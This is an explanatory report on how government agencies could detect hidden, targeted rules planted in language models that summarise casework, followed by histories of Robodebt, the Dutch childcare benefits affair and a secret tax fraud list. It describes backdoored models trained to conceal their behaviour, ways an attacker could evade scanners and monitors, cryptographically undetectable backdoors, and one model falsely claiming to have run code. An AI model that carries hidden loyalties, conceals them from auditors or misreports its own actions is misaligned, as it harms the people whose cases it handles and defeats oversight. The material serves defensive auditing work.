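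Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained half of the models on documents describing it and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in an earlier account that, before any training in concealment, the models trained on documents described their own behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for the models trained on conversations. Asking a model directly is therefore worthwhile, since it takes little effort and a careless attacker may not have trained the model to conceal its behaviour.

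The researchers then trained all the models not to disclose their behaviour, some with a weaker method and others with a stronger one. Across the tools, the agent found an average of 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An agency that suspects tampering does not know which kind of model it has, so it cannot use any of these figures as its own chance of success.

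### Reading the training data

Auditors who search the training data for poisoned text don't have to guess the trigger. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data. Haiku had no information about the loyalty.

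| Share of training data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Diluting the poisoned data did not remove the loyalty, which still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that should have triggered it. Dilution made the monitor's warnings less reliable, but even in the most diluted mixture, a reviewer would have had to read only three flagged conversations to find a poisoned one. The monitor also missed many poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 or 3 of them, depending on the mixture, so the monitor gave its top rating to between about a third and a half of them.

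Colorado could have used this method on its 46,000 fine-tuning examples. Suppose 250 of them were poisoned, and the monitor flagged a third of those and 2% of the clean ones, roughly as it did in the experiment. It would flag about 80 poisoned examples and 900 clean ones. A reviewer could check them all in a few days, and about one in 12 would be poisoned.

A real search would probably be harder. The experiment's poisoned conversations encouraged political violence, which any reader would recognise as alarming. In Colorado's data, a poisoned example might be an ordinary claim followed by sensible questions, with one important question missing. To notice this, the monitor would have to judge what an adjudicator should have asked about that claim. Counting names might be easier, since a rule about one employer would probably need many examples that mentioned it. An employer that appeared in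 250 training examples but only a handful of real claims would be worth investigating.

Some poisoned data may contain nothing suspicious. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which one model passed traits to another through apparently harmless text. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that an attacker could split the poisoning across stages of training so that each part looks innocent. It also warns that the monitor itself could be compromised, and recommends that governments get their testing tools from a different source than the model.

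Most agencies don't have access to the original developer's training data, which matters more than these refinements. An agency can still check all the data it adds itself, and should do so before training, when a bad example is easy to remove.

### Retraining a copy of the model

Kane and colleagues offer a way to test for a suspected behaviour without knowing its trigger. They train a copy of the model on a few hundred open examples of the behaviour, changing only a small share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it more easily than one that does not.

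This worked on all five of their planted models, including the one that left out warnings, and on seven models from *AuditBench* that they chose because the behaviour was clearly present. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6, another Alibaba model, which sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. With only 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, this behaviour reached 64% of its level with all of them free. For two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model, the figure was zero.

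This method is useful to an agency because it can describe the harm it fears even if it doesn't know whom the rule targets. Colorado could have trained copies of its own model and Meta's original on summaries that omit an important fact, and compared how quickly each learned to omit such facts. A difference would have been a reason to investigate, though it would not have shown who was affected. If Meta's original already contained the rule, the two might have learned at the same speed.

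All summarising models leave out facts by mistake, however, so the difference between an ordinary model and one with a planted rule might be small. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires permission to train the model. Some suppliers sell a fine-tuning service, but they would have to adapt it to restrict which weights can change.

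### How closely planted models resemble a real compromise

Planted models may be easier to catch than models that have really been compromised. Researchers usually create them with brief extra training on a single behaviour, which can leave obvious traces. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in their training data had caused some models to end their answers with an imaginary reply from the user. The fault appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts they checked, and almost all of those came from models that had received the stronger concealment training. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an auditor could have used the fault to recognise many of the planted models without discovering what they were hiding.

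In other ways, the experiments may make detection look too hard. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models was fragile. In the models trained on diluted data, it appeared in none or very few of Petri's conversations, even when Petri had full information about it. Some audits may therefore have failed because the rule did not work well outside its usual setting, not because it was well hidden. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable. A more reliable rule would do more harm, but an auditor who happened to trigger it would also be more likely to see it.

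Detection depends more on the type of harm than on the size of the model. An auditor will notice incitement to violence the first time they trigger it, but not a fact missing from a summary. None of these experiments used a planted rule that removed one fact from one person's case, so their detection rates cannot be applied directly to casework.

### Listing the likely targets

An agency has an advantage over most of the auditors in these experiments because it can reasonably guess who might be a target. Plausible targets include people suing the agency, journalists who write about it, officials, whistleblowers, exiled opponents of foreign governments, and large employers that might want favourable treatment. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a loyalty's focus on particular actors gives defenders somewhere to start.

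This gives the agency the knowledge that Lamerton and Roger's auditors lacked at the first three levels. The agency also knows what its model will read and what a harmful summary would leave out, so it has much of the information that those auditors had only at level 5. It should use this information to compare how the model handles different people's files, because asking the model about the people on the list would reveal very little.

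Suppose the agency in the running example lists 500 people and employers and chooses ten realistic files covering different kinds of claim. Running each file 20 times under each name takes 100,000 runs, or about a tenth of the model's normal work for a year. Fifty ordinary names for comparison add another 10,000. Suppose also that a rule changes 35% of the summaries of just one of the ten files, and that natural variation changes 2%. If the agency flags any name for which at least five of a file's 20 summaries change, it has about an 88% chance of catching each target on the list and can expect about 0.2 false alarms in total. The one-file screen of all million names had a much lower chance of catching a target when the rule worked this rarely.

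The list does not help anyone who is not on it. If a contractor's employee has planted a rule against a former partner, or someone has paid to have a neighbour's claim refused, the victim will look like any other claimant. Only a test that covers everyone has a good chance of finding the victim.

Making the list also creates a risk, because a government file of journalists, litigants and whistleblowers would be useful to anyone who wanted to harm them. An agency that uses a supplier's model would also be sending their names to the supplier. The agency can reduce the risk by mixing these names with several thousand ordinary ones, recording no reason for anyone's inclusion, and deleting the list after the test.

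## Can it be found by examining the model's internals?

An agency that holds the model's weights can also examine its internals for signs of a hidden rule, without first guessing whom the rule concerns. Researchers have found many planted backdoors this way, some in models the size of Colorado's. Most either concerned a recognisable subject or produced the same response every time. The rule in the running example is harder to find because it concerns private individuals and removes a different fact from each summary.

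### Weights, activations and a reference model

A model's weights stay the same for every file it reads, but its activations, the numbers it calculates from a particular file, change with every word. The model calculates them in stages called layers. Each layer uses the results of the one before, and the last layer's results determine the next word of the summary. If a model contains a rule about one claimant, something in the weights must change the activations when the model reads that claimant's file.

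Neither set of numbers is labelled, so an auditor cannot look up the weights that deal with police visits. It helps to have a reference model, a similar model that the auditor trusts. For Colorado, the obvious candidate was Meta's original LLaMA-3 8B. But fine-tuning for legitimate work also changes many weights, so a hidden rule would be hard to find among the innocent differences in a direct comparison.

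### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a way to remove the innocent differences first. The auditor gives the suspect model and a clean reference model several thousand harmless messages, and trains the reference until its activations closely match the suspect's. The reference picks up the suspect's ordinary habits, including the effects of legitimate fine-tuning. It does not pick up the hidden rule, because nothing in the harmless messages sets the rule off. The auditor then gives both models new text and measures how much their activations still differ:

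s(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − mₗ(x)‖

Here x is the text, rₗ(x) is the list of the reference model's activations at layer l, and mₗ(x) is the same list for the suspect model. The bars mean the distance between the two lists, and Σₗ adds the distances over all layers. The figures below use a second version of the score, Σₗ(1 − cos θₗ), which uses only the angle θₗ between the two lists, because it usually separated triggers from harmless text more clearly.

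The score is highest for text that contains the trigger, but it also rises for related text, which produces similar activations. One model with a planted rule quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter and messages expressing an obsession with another series did not trigger the quotations, but both had unusually high scores. An auditor who didn't know the rule could have noticed these messages and investigated further.

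To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every model. A language model that had no information about the backdoors wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests. The researchers expressed each group's score as the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless text. In the table, a near miss is text that resembles the trigger but does not meet it. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the trigger all come first.

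| What set the behaviour off | Score with the trigger | Score for near misses | Ranking score (random order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Claimed federal affiliation plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| A user's severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| The string "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| A secret string that unlocks harmful answers | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |
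| Politically sensitive topics about China, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| The same topics, in an early DeepSeek model | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

The second model is the most relevant to casework because its trigger was a combination of facts. It favoured left-leaning, redistributive policies only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Groups of prompts about social policy stood out, including one about education (3.1 standard deviations above average). So did groups in which the user claimed an official or professional role, such as civil rights lawyer (3.0). An auditor would have seen both themes but would still have had to work out that the trigger required both.

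This is still encouraging because screening names and removing names both fail when the trigger consists only of facts. An agency could score groups of files that share a town, an employer or a reason for leaving a job, and see whether any stand out. Nobody has tested whether this works for a combination of three or four facts that fits a single claimant.

The last two rows concern behaviour in released models rather than planted backdoors, and their results are much weaker. A harmful quirk that nobody intended, such as the one CrowdStrike suspected in DeepSeek-R1, may therefore be harder to find than a deliberate backdoor. The researchers also made the test easier by specifying a few of the 518 groups themselves, knowing that these were close to a trigger.

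Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade their method, and found that this weakened the rule. In one version, the rule worked 48% of the time instead of 100%, and the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st. The rule also went off in 8% of cases where it should not have. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the rule from the method without losing it. In casework, a rule that worked half the time could still make many people lose their claims. An auditor who read only the top 5% of groups, or about 26 of them, would have missed the Harry Potter group.

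### Does a private name have a neighbourhood?

The model connects Harry Potter with many related topics because it learned about the books, the characters and their fans from a lot of text. A private claimant's name may appear in the training text only in the examples used to plant the rule. It may resemble other names from the same background, but it has no related topics for an auditor to come across. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find an arbitrary trigger of this kind from general text.

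The method might still show what kind of case the rule affects. It could not recover the secret string in the table, but the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other dangerous activities, the same requests that the backdoor made the model treat differently. In an asylum model, all interviews that mention a police visit might similarly score high. The auditor would then know to include a police visit in the test file when screening names, a test that depends on choosing the right facts.

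An agency could also get round the problem because it already has the names. It could put each of its million claimants' names into a standard file and calculate the score, instead of waiting for a related name to stand out. Both models would read each file once, and neither would have to write a summary. Natural variation would hardly matter, because the score does not depend on a random choice of words.

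If the scores for ordinary names followed a bell curve exactly, a cut-off of five standard deviations would wrongly flag about 0.3 people in a million. The triggers of all eight planted backdoors in the study scored higher than that. Real scores would fit the curve less closely because a rare name may produce unusual activations for innocent reasons. The agency would therefore have to follow up any flagged name with an identity swap. It should also use invented names in the harmless text. Otherwise the text might include a target's name, and the reference could learn the rule it is supposed to lack. No published study has tried such a screen.

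An omission may be harder to detect than the behaviours in the study. Haselhorst and colleagues measured activations at the last word of the prompt, before the model began its answer. If a model leaves a police visit out of a summary, its activations might not differ from normal until it reaches the point where the visit belongs. An auditor could also measure activations while the model writes, but this would lose much of the saving in computation.

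The result also depends on the reference model. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the trigger scores fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0, below the cut-off suggested above. Colorado could avoid this loss by using Meta's original model as the reference. But if the rule was already in Meta's model, the difference between the two models might disappear. To cover that possibility, Colorado would have to repeat the test with another company's model and accept a weaker signal.

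### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs no reference model (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It is based on three features of backdoored models, which Microsoft calls signatures.

The first is an unusual pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of the rest. The words of a trigger strongly influence one another but have little effect on the rest of the prompt. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of the model's attention. The trigger also makes the model's output much more predictable.

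The second signature is that backdoored models tend to memorise the text that planted the backdoor. If an auditor gives such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, it often reproduces some of that text, including the trigger. The third is that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, may also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, one fragment of a five-part trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

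The scanner combines these signatures in four steps. It has the model write 510 pieces of text from the opening marker, using different settings. It then looks for recurring fragments and scores each one by how strongly it produces the unusual attention pattern and changes the output. Finally, it adds each of the ten highest-scoring fragments to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's answers change.

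Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a hostile phrase when given the trigger, and it identified 36 of them. Twelve of the 41 were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, close relatives of Colorado's model, and the scanner identified ten of those. It also identified five of six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

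The researchers did not test the scanner on anything like a summary with a fact missing. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft describes the results on insecure code only as promising. The final step also depends on recognising when the output gets worse. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that finds security flaws, and an agency would need one that counts missing facts. The agency would also have to try the candidate triggers on realistic case files, because a rule about police visits would not affect answers to unrelated questions.

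Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that their scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Someone who wanted to harm one claimant without affecting people with similar names would have a reason to do this even if they weren't trying to evade the scanner.

The scanner's biggest weakness may be its reliance on memorised text. Haselhorst and colleagues had their Harry Potter model write 512 pieces of text from nothing, and only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the rule. In Microsoft's tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the text that the models produced, depending on the model and the task. The difference is probably due to the training data. About half of the training examples for Microsoft's models contained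 the trigger, always in the same words, whereas only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's examples set off its rule, in varied wording. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only whether their model would reproduce memorised examples of the trigger, so their result does not show that the whole scanner would have failed.

Their own score helped to find the one relevant text, ranking it second out of 512. An agency could combine the methods in the same way by having its model generate text freely and then scoring the output.

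The memorisation test might work better on a rule about one claimant than it did on the Harry Potter rule, because the same name would probably appear in many of the examples that planted the rule. An agency could search the model's output for names on its list of claimants. Colorado fine-tuned its model on past cases, so some real names might appear for that reason alone, but one that kept recurring would deserve investigation. The output could also contain personal information, so the agency would have to protect it as carefully as the claims.

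It may be possible to find a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights alone and used it to rank every word fragment in the model's vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked fragment was part of the trigger. This method needs no neighbourhood, so it could work for a trigger that is a private name. But models split unfamiliar names into short fragments that many other names share, and both models in the study were about a twentieth the size of Colorado's. The method also failed to rank the trigger first overall in eight models whose training had penalised the pattern it detects.

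### Probes for sleeper agents

A probe is a simple formula that multiplies a model's activations by a set of numbers and adds the results into a single score. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built probes to detect when sleeper agents, models with planted backdoors like those in Hubinger and colleagues' study, were about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random case of imminent misbehaviour would score higher than a random normal case more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes achieved this even though the researchers had built them from general pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger.

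The result may not hold for other kinds of model, or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Those sleeper agents also misbehaved in obvious ways, whereas leaving a sentence out of a summary may barely resemble misbehaviour in the model's activations.

A probe can detect a backdoor only when the model's input contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, because an auditor checking a downloaded model rarely has such an input. It is less of a problem for a casework agency, which could run the probe on every live file, because a targeted claimant's file would contain the trigger.

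The probe would still produce many false alarms if the targets were very rare. Suppose it flags 99% of the affected files and 1% of the others. In the running example, it would flag about 50 affected files a year and about 10,000 unaffected ones. The agency could then rerun all the flagged files under pseudonyms, which would take far less computing than running all million files twice.

### Recognising a trigger and disabling it

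Even if an auditor finds the part of a model that responds to a claimant's name, removing it may not stop the model from mistreating that claimant, according to *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers deliberately gave them harmless backdoors. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make a Gaperon model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German.

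Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features were active whenever the French trigger appeared and inactive otherwise. But switching off the ones in the model's attention made almost no difference, and the model still answered in French.

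Other features did control the behaviour. These were in the residual stream, the running total of results that each layer adds to and passes on. When the researchers switched off a set of them in a middle layer, the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French fell from 82% to 3%, and the share for German fell from 92% to zero. Activating a single feature made the model answer in French 89% of the time without the trigger. After trying to repair a model, an agency should therefore run the identity swap again, because deleting a feature that recognises a name may leave the rule working.

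To imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, Antoun and colleagues also trained some of the autoencoders on text that did not contain it. Individual features still detected the triggers fairly well, scoring 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the researchers chose these features by comparing prompts that contained the trigger with prompts that did not. Without that comparison, an auditor would have faced tens of thousands of features with no easy way to tell which ones mattered. The method also gave unreliable results on a model with 24 billion parameters.

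An agency is more likely to know what harm it fears than what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to its trigger, using sparse autoencoders and related methods. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and left out arbitrary strings. They succeeded with simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic models. Sparse autoencoders are therefore more useful for investigating a name that a screen has already flagged than for finding one.

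### Backdoors that no test could find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for deciding loan applications. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by slightly changing its details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It can then sell approvals to customers, and the bank's accuracy tests show nothing wrong.

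Goldwasser and colleagues define two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient program limited to querying the model can find an input on which the backdoored and normal versions give different answers. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient program can tell the two versions apart even with all the weights. "Efficient" means the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out searches that would take longer than the age of the universe.

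*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that someone can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, that is infeasible to detect by querying the model (black-box undetectable). The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and which modern cryptography depends on. The paper also gives proofs for white-box undetectable backdoors, which are infeasible to detect even by inspecting the model's weights. These proofs assume that other mathematical problems are hard, and they cover only two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer. They do not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this completely in a large language model.

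The black-box result also depends on a trigger that nobody could find by trial and error. A claimant's name is easy to find this way because an agency can try a million names. A secret code in the filing would be harder to find. An employer might pay for such a code and add it to its reply in every disputed claim, and neither testing names nor removing them would reveal it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that these limits do not protect every backdoor in a language model. The proof concerns backdoors that an attacker plants through labelled training examples, some that meet the trigger condition and some that do not. Such a backdoor works only if the model can learn the condition from those examples, in which case an auditor with the same number of examples can learn it in the same way.

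Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret condition was easy to learn, the backdoored models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the condition was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither set of models did better than guessing.

An agency would have difficulty getting the examples, because it would need files that it already knew had set off the rule, and those are what it is trying to find. Kaneko had some success producing examples with an existing search tool. They were good enough to reconstruct triggers that combined up to eight phrases, but usually not triggers that combined ten. However, the tool had been told exactly what response to look for, and an agency would not know which fact a model was going to omit.

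The proof does not apply to an attacker who can change the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues for giving a language model cryptographic backdoors that an auditor cannot trigger, even with access to the weights. A data poisoner could not do this, but an insider at the developer might be able to, as might someone who replaces the model file with a compromised copy. A clean result from any of the methods above therefore does less to rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled insider than one planted by a data poisoner.

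Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model trained by an untrusted party must assume it may contain a backdoor, and they recommend looking for protections that work without detecting it. Blinding is one such protection, at least against rules that depend on a name.

### Who can run these tests

Colorado's labour department can use every method described here, because it controls the machines that hold the model's weights. The methods also need little computing. All of the experiments by Haselhorst and colleagues together took tens of hours on a specialised processor.

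The Home Office cannot run any of these tests on GPT-4o. Microsoft states that its scanner does not work on models available only through an API. A company that holds the weights would have to run the tests and report the results, so the Home Office would be relying on a supplier to investigate its own product. If an insider at the supplier had planted a rule, the people testing for it would be that insider's colleagues, and might even include the insider.

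An agency that uses more than one model has to examine each of them, including any that transcribes speech. Microsoft has tested its scanner only on language models, so the results do not show whether the scanner could find a trigger in a recording.

None of these methods can reveal a rule outside the model, such as the filter that blocked "David Mayer" in ChatGPT or the line added to Grok's system prompt.

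## How did earlier automated-decision failures stay hidden, and what exposed them?

The tests described so far work only if somebody runs them and admits what they find. In several failures of automated decision-making, people inside the organisation had evidence of the fault years before the public did. The best documented are Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands, the Post Office's Horizon system in the United Kingdom and MiDAS in Michigan.

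All of these cases show how a fault can harm people for years while most of them have no idea it has happened to anyone else. However, none of the systems was a language model or had a planted trigger. Robodebt and MiDAS applied crude rules to very large numbers of people, and Horizon had ordinary software bugs. The closest precedent for a hidden rule about named people is the Dutch tax authority's secret fraud list.

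### Robodebt: guessing a fortnight's pay from a year's

People on income support in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and the law generally bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Robodebt, which began in 2015, checked these reports against the annual pay figures that employers send to the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system spread a person's annual pay evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked the person to show that they had reported correctly, and demanded repayment if they did not.

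Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for six months, then claims benefit for six months while earning nothing. Averaging the year's $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 for each, so the student appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or $13,000 in total.

Before Robodebt, staff examined the file and could require an employer to supply information. They seldom used averages, and usually only with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. Recipients might have to find payslips from five years earlier, and those who could not might also have to pay a 10% penalty. The first phase covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, whereas staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 for each year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection of passages from the official inquiry by the campaign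 group Self Employed Australia.

Human Services had evidence against averaging before the scheme began. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand in 2014, and just over 95% of them differed. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its proposal. The version a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 stated that there would be no change to how income was assessed.

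About 60% of the 2,600 people in a pilot that year did not respond to the department, so at full scale the scheme would have to calculate most debts from averages. Officials drafted a briefing on these results for the head of the department but did not send it.

### Tribunal rulings that nobody else could use

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and told Human Services to recalculate using fortnightly salary records. The department's lawyers found no legal error in the ruling and did not appeal.

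The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have taken the case to a second level, where the findings would have become public. The department kept its defeats private by not appealing them. Other recipients could not cite the rulings, and tribunal members hearing similar cases might not know about them. Human Services kept a running summary of the rulings, so it could see a pattern that no recipient could, but it continued to use averages for everyone else. In 2018, Social Services dropped an appeal after being advised in an internal legal note that the appeal would make the question of legality public.

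Staff had also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that the department head had failed to engage with her concerns.

By then the press was heavily criticising the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had begun an inquiry. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman's staff. When they asked further questions, the department sent them that advice with new advice that supported averaging as a last resort, and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme between the two. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, and both departments used the report to answer their critics. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption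 Commission found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against a Human Services manager who had misled Social Services officials in 2015, and found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

Outside scrutiny did not expose the failure either. Human Services hired the consultancy PwC in 2017, but the head of the department decided that its critical report should not be finalised. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid for the advice but did nothing with it for more than a year. In March 2019, the Ombudsman removed a section about legality from a follow-up report after the new head of Human Services objected.

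Court cases ended the scheme. Two recipients, Ms Masterton and Deanna Amato, went to the Federal Court in 2019, and the Royal Commission found that the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases. But the litigation led the government to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the legislation. The government stopped basing debts solely on averages in November 2019, five years after the first legal advice, and closed the scheme in June 2020. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

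The Royal Commission concluded that individual appeals could not affect a failure of this size. That was true of the tribunal appeals, but the individual claims of Masterton and Amato did have an effect, because Victoria Legal Aid brought them in a public court as test cases to challenge the method itself.

### What Australia has done since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them about automated decisions. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their use of automation in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness. Beyond these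 two, the commission wanted the tribunal to publish important first-level rulings and officials to have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman.

According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 recommendations it counted. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the changes to the budget process and the Ombudsman are now in place. The framework for automated decisions is not yet in place. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had assigned the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development.

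Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 because the framework still did not exist. The government was unlikely to support it and was still consulting, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on her website. Automation has continued to spread. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, criticised a bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme that would allow automated decisions with few safeguards.

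Publishing the business rules would have exposed Robodebt, because anyone can understand from one sentence what averaging does to a student's income. Publication would do much less to expose a rule in a language model's weights, because no document describes that rule. The proposed audit body would be more useful, provided it could run its own tests on the model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

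The Dutch tax authority paid parents a benefit in advance towards the cost of childcare. If it decided that a parent had broken a rule, it often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It did this even when the parent had made only a small mistake, such as not paying all of the family's share of the costs.

The authority's fraud teams investigated childminding agencies and treated all the parents who used a suspect agency as possible fraudsters. Separately, a risk model scored applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. In a 2020 report, the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the official who received a high-scoring application got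 no explanation of the score. The official therefore had to find a reason for suspicion in the file.

Parents who challenged a decision often could not see the evidence. The tax authority left relevant documents out of some of the files it sent to the courts, and parents who asked for their own files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. In a March 2017 memo, one of the authority's legal advisers wrote that the authority had wronged parents who used one childminding agency and should compensate them. The memo did not become public until 2020.

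The parents from that agency had lost their benefits in 2014. A lawyer who represented many of them could compare their cases, and the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of them in 2017. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament then pursued the matter until ministers admitted in 2019 that something had gone badly wrong. The authority turned out to have treated tens of thousands of parents unjustly.

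In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), examined fraud policy more widely and warned that something similar could happen again.

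### The secret fraud list

The tax authority also kept a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV) from November 2013 to February 2020. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported its investigation of the database in *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). Each entry gave a person's citizen service number, some standard details and a large free-text box, sometimes with an email or photograph attached. Entries came from anonymous tips, the police, local councils and the tax authority's own fraud-detection algorithms. Staff copied in entries from an older system and did not delete old ones, so the list grew to about half a million entries on at least 244,273 people.

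Officials could consult the list when they assessed a tax return or a benefit application. Debt collectors and criminal investigators used it too. A person on the list might face closer checks or lose money. Most people on it did not know it existed, and they usually did not find out even when an entry led the authority to send them questions.

Many of the suspicions were unproven. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), some entries labelled a person a fraudster without a proper investigation, and staff had ticked the fraud box in 46.9% of entries in one of the database's tables. If an investigation found no fraud, officials often did not record the result, so the suspicion remained for the next official to read.

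FSV affected people much as a hidden conditional rule would. The condition was being on the list, which the authority did not disclose, and a listed taxpayer could be treated differently from an unlisted one with an identical return. To the taxpayer, this treatment would have looked like a routine check. Re-running a selection without the list might have shown the difference, but nobody outside the authority knew the list existed.

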